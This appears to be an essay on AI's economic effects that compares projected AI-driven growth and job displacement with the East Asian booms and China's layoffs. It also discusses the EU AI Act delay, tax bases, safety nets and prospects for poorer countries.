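Other surveys ask somewhat different questions. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that in August 2025, 37 percent of workers used generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, on the job, and 55 percent of the population used it for any purpose.

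In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies about 0.6 percent fewer jobs.

The history of electricity suggests why a technology can be widely used before it brings large gains. The San Francisco Fed (2026) dates commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the transformation of factories to the 1920s. Between those dates, many owners just replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. AI needs less new wiring, but a firm that uses it to write reports faster still has to change what it does with those reports to gain much.

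Programming is the clearest case because AI has advanced furthest there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180 percent increase, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

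The extra code may have improved the products in ways that don't show up in the number of releases. The simpler reading is that reviewing, testing and deciding what to build now take most of the time. The fixed-proportions formula gives a 30 percent gain when AI takes over about 23 percent of the work. Agents that can also test and review would raise that share, so the gap between 180 and 30 percent may be temporary.

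### Young workers in exposed jobs

An early effect of AI on a small group of workers would be hard to see in national employment figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such an effect using records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment across age groups month by month from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the summer of 2025.

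Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment was nearly 20 percent below its 2022 peak. The losses were largest where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and they affected the number of jobs more than pay.

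Critics have offered other explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which hit technology firms hard, and many of them had overhired during the pandemic. A tax change that year also made software development more expensive. Job advertisements for programmers were already falling before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, so a shock that hits a whole company can't produce the result. The result could still arise if companies that had hired too many programmers cut junior programmers but kept junior accountants. The timing is harder for them to explain, because few firms had reorganized work around AI in 2023.

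Two other studies found little sign that AI had changed the labor market. In late 2025 researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out effects of AI on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent through 2024.

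These findings are compatible with the payroll data. The Danish study follows people who had jobs, so it provides little evidence about graduates whom nobody hired, and a change among workers under 26 barely affects the overall occupational mix. The affected group is also small. If a fifth of the roughly 12 million employed Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed jobs, a 13 percent shortfall is about 300,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of the labor force over nearly three years. By comparison, China's state firms laid off roughly 3 percent of urban workers each year at the worst of xiagang.

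A hiring freeze is a mild way to shrink an occupation, similar to how Korean farming shrank as young people went elsewhere. Whether it stays mild depends on whether the young people who would have been hired find other work. Payroll data record jobs, not people out of work, so they can't show whether that happens.

### A postponed law and an early political reaction

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in 2024, tries to regulate the technology ahead of time. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, firms must assess risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The first of these duties were due on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them to December 2, 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU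 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The main official reason for the 16-month postponement was that the technical standards firms need in order to comply were not ready. That is more respectable than a factory's influence over a ministry, but it has the same effect on timing. The law's central duties will begin more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, it will rise more than fourfold during the postponement alone.

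Europe can also move quickly. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The harm was visible and easy to describe, and few respectable firms stood to lose from the ban.

In the United States, the strongest resistance has been local. Residents' opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totaled $85 billion, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest this could slow AI itself, because progress may need ever more computing.

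The issue reached national politics in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and on children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). People can already see the higher bills and the chatbot use, but the concern about jobs is mostly about future losses, since the measured effect is small.

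Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes in the midterms outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those favoring safety rules did well. The article described strong legislation on AI as much more likely under the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

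## Which lessons carry over to AI-driven growth

Writers on AI have cited the East Asian booms mainly to show that very fast growth is possible. In *The Great Inflection?* (*Asterisk*, 2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most human work would bring explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's average rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu thought it 65 percent likely and pointed to double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason not to dismiss such rates in advance. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 percent and replied that none of those booms came from "a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy."

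Clancy is right about the cause of the booms. *Neoclassical China*, an economics paper, finds that a standard growth model with a catch-up process added fits China and its neighbors well. It projects that US output growth will overtake China's by 2034, when most of the catching up is over. The speeds also differ, since the Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year would be unprecedented even for a country catching up. Still, the booms show that a society can build factories and move workers fast enough to double its output every seven to ten years.

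Neither debater discussed how people in those countries coped with the speed. How they coped depended on conditions that AI-driven growth may or may not reproduce, and whether it does will vary with how much AI raises growth. In a modest case, AI adds about one percentage point to annual growth, so a rich economy grows at roughly 3 percent a year. In a fast case, it raises growth several-fold. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible.

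| Condition in the fast-growing economies | Modest case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers had better jobs to move to | Holds if adoption is slow enough for people to retrain | Holds only while much of the work still needs people |
| Labor was scarce, so pay rose | Holds for workers who do what AI can't | Fails if AI can do nearly everything |
| Governments could copy rules | Fails for the leading countries | Fails, and rules fall behind faster |
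| The workforce was young | Fails, at a modest cost | Fails, at a high cost |
| Foreign buyers absorbed the output | Holds, but matters little | Fails for the world as a whole |
| Tax revenue grew with output | Holds | Holds if governments can tax profits |
| Rulers needed public support | Holds, with safety nets already in place | Holds if voters keep their influence when their work loses value |
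| Poor countries could export from factories | Holds | Fails once robots undercut low wages |

### Better jobs to move to

Most people who changed jobs during the Asian booms moved to better-paid work. A farmer's daughter in Taiwan could earn more in a factory, and she could get the job without much schooling.

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI will break this pattern. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants could move to factory jobs because farm machines couldn't do that work. But AI is improving at many kinds of thinking at once. Someone who loses a junior job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may take the junior jobs in all three. It may also learn the new jobs that a growing economy creates, because developers find out what a model does badly and train the next one to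 do it better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that jobs may stay plentiful even if AI advances a great deal, because earlier automation was followed by strong real wage gains for many people, although it caused significant hardship for displaced workers. Clancy adds that machines took over human tasks throughout the 20th century while American growth stayed near 2 percent and people kept finding other work.

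The calmer reading is more convincing if AI adds only a percentage point to growth, because the technology is then probably still leaving most tasks to people, and the harm depends mainly on how fast the transition happens. In the November 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati calculates that shortening the transition by 70 percent raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good from 8 to 26 percent. The gains from the faster transition still offset its losses if full adoption makes the remaining labor 7.2 percent more productive, or 12 percent if only market output counts.

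AI in the fast case would easily meet that standard, so a government that looked only at the total would approve the speed, even though a quarter of displaced workers never returned to work.

A high growth rate would also be a weaker sign of demand for labor than it was in Korea or Taiwan, where growth came largely from putting people to work in factories. If AI leaves many tasks to people, firms will compete to hire them, and displaced workers will be able to find other jobs as long as they can learn those tasks. If AI can do nearly everything, output could grow even faster, but displaced workers would have few jobs to move to.

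### China's layoffs beside AI adoption

China's xiagang layoffs give a sense of scale. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, compares an adoption speed of 0.15 with one of 0.60 in an economy where AI eventually takes over 35 percent of the work. His S-curve formula gives peak displacement of

slow: 0.35 × 0.15 ÷ 4 = 1.3 percent of workers a year

fast: 0.35 × 0.60 ÷ 4 = 5.3 percent of workers a year

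China's rate of roughly 3 percent a year is an average over the worst four years, so the table also averages the AI paths over their busiest years.

| | Yearly average, worst four years | Total, worst seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI adoption | 1.3% | 9% |
| Chinese state firms | about 3% | about 15% |
| Chinese state firms and collectives | over 3% | up to 27% |
| Fast AI adoption | 4.7% | 27% |

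The slow path displaces workers at less than half China's pace and takes about 29 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of full adoption. The fast path runs at about one and a half times China's pace. Within seven years it displaces as large a share of workers as China did by the widest count, which overstates layoffs. Levy Yeyati estimates current adoption speed at 0.3 to 0.6, which implies peak displacement of 2.6 to 5.3 percent, so a shock on China's scale is well within his range.

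Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. If a tenth of all workers held such jobs, AI would displace 1 to 5 percent of the workforce a year. The measured loss so far, about 0.2 percent of the American labor force over nearly three years, is far below even the low end of that range.

The formula overstates layoffs because it counts every automated job as a layoff, but firms can also give people different work or not replace those who leave. Even 5 percent a year would be less than half the usual rate of American layoffs. But most people laid off in normal times look for the same kind of job elsewhere, which is harder when their occupation has been automated and has fewer openings everywhere.

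China's figures also cover only urban workers, although most of the workforce was rural at the time. Workers laid off in China looked for jobs in an economy growing about 9 percent a year, where new private firms were hiring. In the modest case, displaced workers would face 3 percent growth. Displacement could still be fast, and the worst combination would be rapid adoption of AI that is good enough to replace people but adds little to output.

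### Scarce labor

Korean employers raised pay for years before unions were free, because they had to compete for workers. Trammell explains the mechanism with hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, hands become scarce and their price rises. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found strong evidence that capital is not highly substitutable for labor in the American economy. If AI still leaves important tasks to people, pay should keep rising as capital accumulates, and labor's share of income might even rise.

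The lesson therefore holds for the modest case, though the people who get raises may not be the ones who lose their jobs. Electricians and nurses might gain while clerks do not, much as Japan's coal miners lost jobs while its factories were short of workers.

If robots and computers can do all the work, Trammell expects nearly all income to go to their owners. Besiroglu thinks human labor could then lose most of its value. He adds that AI might help suppress protests, and that owners could put data centers far from cities, where sabotage is harder. In early 1979, Iran's oil workers could help bring down the shah because the state could not pump oil without them.

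Trammell argues that ordinary people could keep some power even when production no longer needs them, since the ability to cause damage may remain widespread. Society would have to preserve that power on purpose, much as office workers go to the gym to replace the exercise they no longer get at work. Unlike going to the gym, which is an individual choice, this arrangement would need the consent of the people whose power it limits, and Trammell doesn't describe an institution that could secure that consent.

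Who owns assets matters more when wages make up less of people's income. Land reform in Japan, Korea and Taiwan gave many families an asset before the boom began, while 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022. The Gini coefficient for Americans is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. A shift of income from workers to shareholders would therefore start from very unequal ownership. In the modest case, most people would still live on wages, so the unequal distribution of shares would do less harm.

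### Rules to copy

China was able to copy its limit for fine particles from a World Health Organization target. The countries that lead in AI have few foreign rules to copy, though the countries that follow them can copy the European Union's AI Act or wait to see how it works.

The main difficulty, however, was enforcing rules, not copying them. In Japan, Korea and China, a rule usually existed for years before officials enforced it. That lesson applies to AI in both cases.

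The same delay would do more harm if technology advanced faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI compressing a century of technological progress into ten years while many political institutions keep their fixed schedules. At that pace, technology would change more in the 11 years Japan took to control the smoke at Yokkaichi than it would in a century at today's speed. Governments usually learn by trial and error, but the next technology would arrive before they had evidence about the last one. AI advisers could help officials analyze the choices, though people would still have to make them.

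Enforcement may also become harder. Officials at Minamata had one factory to watch. Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60 percent a year, or roughly ten-thousandfold in ten years. At that rate, a rule that covers a few large companies today would eventually have to cover hobbyists.

The best counterargument is that rich countries already have many rules. Clancy lists drug trials, planning permission, aviation approval, and the licenses that doctors, lawyers and plumbers need. AI would have to satisfy these before it could change much of the economy, so in these fields the rules are in place before the technology arrives. In a 2021 review of Davidson's report on explosive growth, the economist Benjamin Jones expects the owners and workers who would lose from new technology to try to block it.

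Existing law should therefore limit the damage in the modest case, at least in regulated work. It offers less protection against uses that need no license, such as chatbots for children. In the fast case, keeping the old rules will slow growth, but governments that drop them to grow faster will have little time to write new ones.

### A young workforce

Young people did most of the moving during the Asian booms, while those who stayed behind or stopped working were mostly older.

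Rich countries are adopting AI with much older populations. Across the OECD, the number of older people per 100 of working age rose from 19 in 1980 to 31 in 2023, and the OECD projects 52 by 2060. Older workers also train less. About a third of people aged 60 to 65 take part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44.

*Too Old to Adjust* modifies Levy Yeyati's model of the retraining queue so that older workers finish retraining at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up each year. At the model's base rates, 20 percent of younger job seekers finish retraining each year and 2 percent give up, so about 9 percent eventually leave the labor force for good. Among older job seekers, 12 percent finish and 5 percent give up, so about 29 percent leave. This calculation leaves out crowding and wages, which change the rates in the full model.

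Levy Yeyati calculates that the best adoption speed is 0.28 when 55 percent of displaced workers are young, compared with 0.36 when age makes no difference. Part of that gap comes from his value judgment that an older worker's permanent exit is 50 percent worse than a younger worker's.

The size of the age effect is also uncertain. One of his charts shows the best speed rising from 0.24 to 0.35 as the young share of displaced workers rises from 35 to 75 percent, but his text gives 0.154 for a young share of 30 percent and 0.263 for 75 percent. Both imply that an older workforce should adopt AI more slowly.

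So far AI seems to have hurt the young more. Levy Yeyati cites a Goldman Sachs analyst's estimate that the unemployment gap between American workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 has widened by about 0.6 percentage points since generative AI began to spread. He argues that both groups can be hurt, because AI may take over junior tasks first, while older people who lose their jobs later find it harder to recover.

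One advantage of an aging workforce is that occupations can shrink through retirement, much as Korean farming did, but the help would be limited. If 2 percent of people in exposed jobs retire each year, the rate Lehr and Restrepo assume for all workers, retirement would cover about a quarter of the job losses at the peak of slow adoption and 7 percent at the peak of fast adoption.

Either way, rich countries have lost the advantage of a young workforce. The loss matters most in the fast case, because retraining places would have to open quickly. Governments may struggle to pay for them, since the OECD expects age-related spending to rise by more than 6 percent of output by 2060.

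### Foreign buyers

The Asian exporters were too small to drive down world prices. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), so expanding several-fold would change the prices of what it sells.

Falling prices are a general limit on this kind of growth. Jones notes that in 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet farming is now only a couple of percent of the American economy, partly because corn has become cheap. An activity that AI makes almost free could also shrink as a share of the economy.

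Davidson replied that people could consume far more than they do. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people spent over $1 million. Giving everyone that standard of living would multiply output a hundredfold without requiring new kinds of goods.

People need money to buy what they want. When Korea exported radios, the customers earned their wages in other countries, so sales did not depend on what Korean factories paid. An AI boom that covered the whole world would have no outside customers. Firms would have to sell to the people whose jobs AI was changing, or rely on investment and on spending by the owners of AI.

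Forethought, a research group, gives reasons to expect trade to flourish anyway. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would gain by working with other countries. An American AI system might, for example, direct German workers in a German factory. That would spread income between countries but not necessarily within them.

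Limited foreign demand is not a serious obstacle in the modest case, since a rich economy growing 3 percent a year can sell most of the extra output at home. If only one country grew very fast, it could rely on foreign buyers for a while, as the Asian economies did, but the whole world could not grow that fast by selling abroad.

### Tax revenue

Growth raised government revenue in Korea and Taiwan each year, which helped pay for health insurance and pensions. Rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages, so AI could shrink their tax base even while output rises.

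Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits, and wages are 60 percent of national income. Its revenue is

0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24 for every 100 of output

If wages fell to 30 percent of income, tax revenue would drop from 24 to 19.5 percent of income. Output would have to rise by 23 percent to restore the lost revenue, which would take about seven years at 3 percent growth and a little over two at 10 percent. If the extra profits went to companies abroad and escaped tax, revenue would drop to 15 percent, and output would have to rise by 60 percent. Countries that import their AI may therefore face the tightest budgets.

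In the modest case, wages would probably remain most of national income, so revenue should keep growing with output. The fast case could bring in more money overall, but governments would have to collect much more of it from profits. Trammell argues that taxing profits will get harder. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its taxes, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade with a 5 percent return, but in less than a year with a 100 percent return. Robot factories would also be easier to move because they would not need skilled workers nearby.

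Trammell nevertheless thinks redistribution could become politically easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited wealth as less fair than pay. This may be true, but a government can't tax capital that has moved abroad, even if voters want it to. He concludes that an effective tax would need strong international cooperation, which he expects to become more difficult.

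### Safety nets and elections

China laid off millions of workers while it was still building unemployment insurance, and Taiwan brought forward health insurance because opposition parties were gaining votes. Rich democracies already have both social insurance programs and elections as they face AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei bases his case for optimism about inequality within these countries partly on their greater capacity to run universal programs and their responsiveness to citizens.

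The record on displaced workers is less encouraging. American aid for people who lost jobs to imports replaced almost none of their lost income. Jones notes that governments already struggle with displacement at ordinary growth rates. Programs this small would fall even further short if AI displaced workers more quickly.

Elections let voters peacefully replace a failing government without replacing the political system, which gives rich countries an advantage in the modest case. Indonesia's slump, by contrast, ended in riots and Suharto's resignation.

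The fast case is harder to judge because workers might lose economic power before they lose the vote. Trammell describes the argument that democracy spread when industry made large numbers of workers valuable and easy to organize. If that is the main reason democracy lasts, it could weaken once employers no longer need workers. Trammell thinks people can keep democratic control anyway. The Asian cases offer some support, since Taiwan's farmers won more by voting and demonstrating than its factory workers did. But Taiwan's rulers governed an economy that depended on its people.

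Public resistance might appear well before AI has changed most jobs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes forecasts in which society drifts toward disaster without organized opposition. People respond to what they expect, so the prospect of advanced AI alone could set off major conflict.

His argument draws on historical analogies rather than measurement, but it fits Hirschman's tunnel effect, in which people tolerate others getting ahead only while they expect to gain later themselves. People who expect AI to take their jobs have no such reason to be patient.

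### The factory route for poorer countries

*The East Asian Miracle*, a 1993 World Bank study, reports that the eight economies it covered grew five times as fast as sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1985. Export factories that hired cheap labor were central to their success.

Trammell, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that full automation would end this kind of catch-up growth. If machines could replace workers everywhere, a large labor force would no longer attract factories. Each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it already had. Natural resources would not make up for a lack of capital, since they earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

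Poor countries could also fall behind by adopting AI late. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) by Coefficient Giving, which makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. In the paper's central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and poor ones follow ten years later. If full automation brings 18 percent growth a year, as Coefficient Giving assumes, the delay leaves average income in poor countries at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

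Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives that delay from the falling cost of machines. A firm automates a job when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, so the delay depends on

years of delay = years for machine costs to halve × number of halvings needed

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long low wages might protect an export factory. In one of Coefficient Giving's examples, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year, while a worker costs $65,000 in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The robot's cost would have to fall by a factor of 25 to match the worker's in Lilongwe, which would take about 14 years if it halved every three years.

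Success would shorten that time by raising wages. If wages in Malawi rose 7 percent a year, as they did in Korea, the robot would be cheaper than a worker in about 11 years. If it could also do the work of three people, it would take about seven. Korea grew fast for 41 years, so a country that started now might begin to industrialize through exports but run out of time before it became rich.

The calculation depends on robots learning to do most factory work. Coefficient Giving concedes that if they don't, poor countries with many young workers could specialize in exporting physical goods, and its main argument would matter much less. Those countries may then keep exporting clothes for longer than call-center services, because AI is currently better at office tasks than at physical ones.

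Amodei suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries match or exceed the roughly 10 percent annual growth that several East Asian economies achieved. His dream scenario is 20 percent a year, which would multiply output about sixfold in ten years. He acknowledges that corruption and weak institutions are obstacles, and that automation is a particular problem for countries that have not yet industrialized.

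Better advice from AI would probably help less than hoped, since Korea's industrial policy depended on a capable bureaucracy. AI might do more good by handling routine administration, such as collecting taxes or checking whether subsidized firms export.

New technology could also reach poor countries through trade, as mobile phones did. Forethought expects AI to spread widely unless governments work hard to stop it, but most of the factories that would adopt it are in richer places than Malawi. It also warns that the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on AI chip exports so that they outgrow authoritarian rivals. A poor country outside the leading bloc could then lose access to the technology as well as its advantage in cheap labor.
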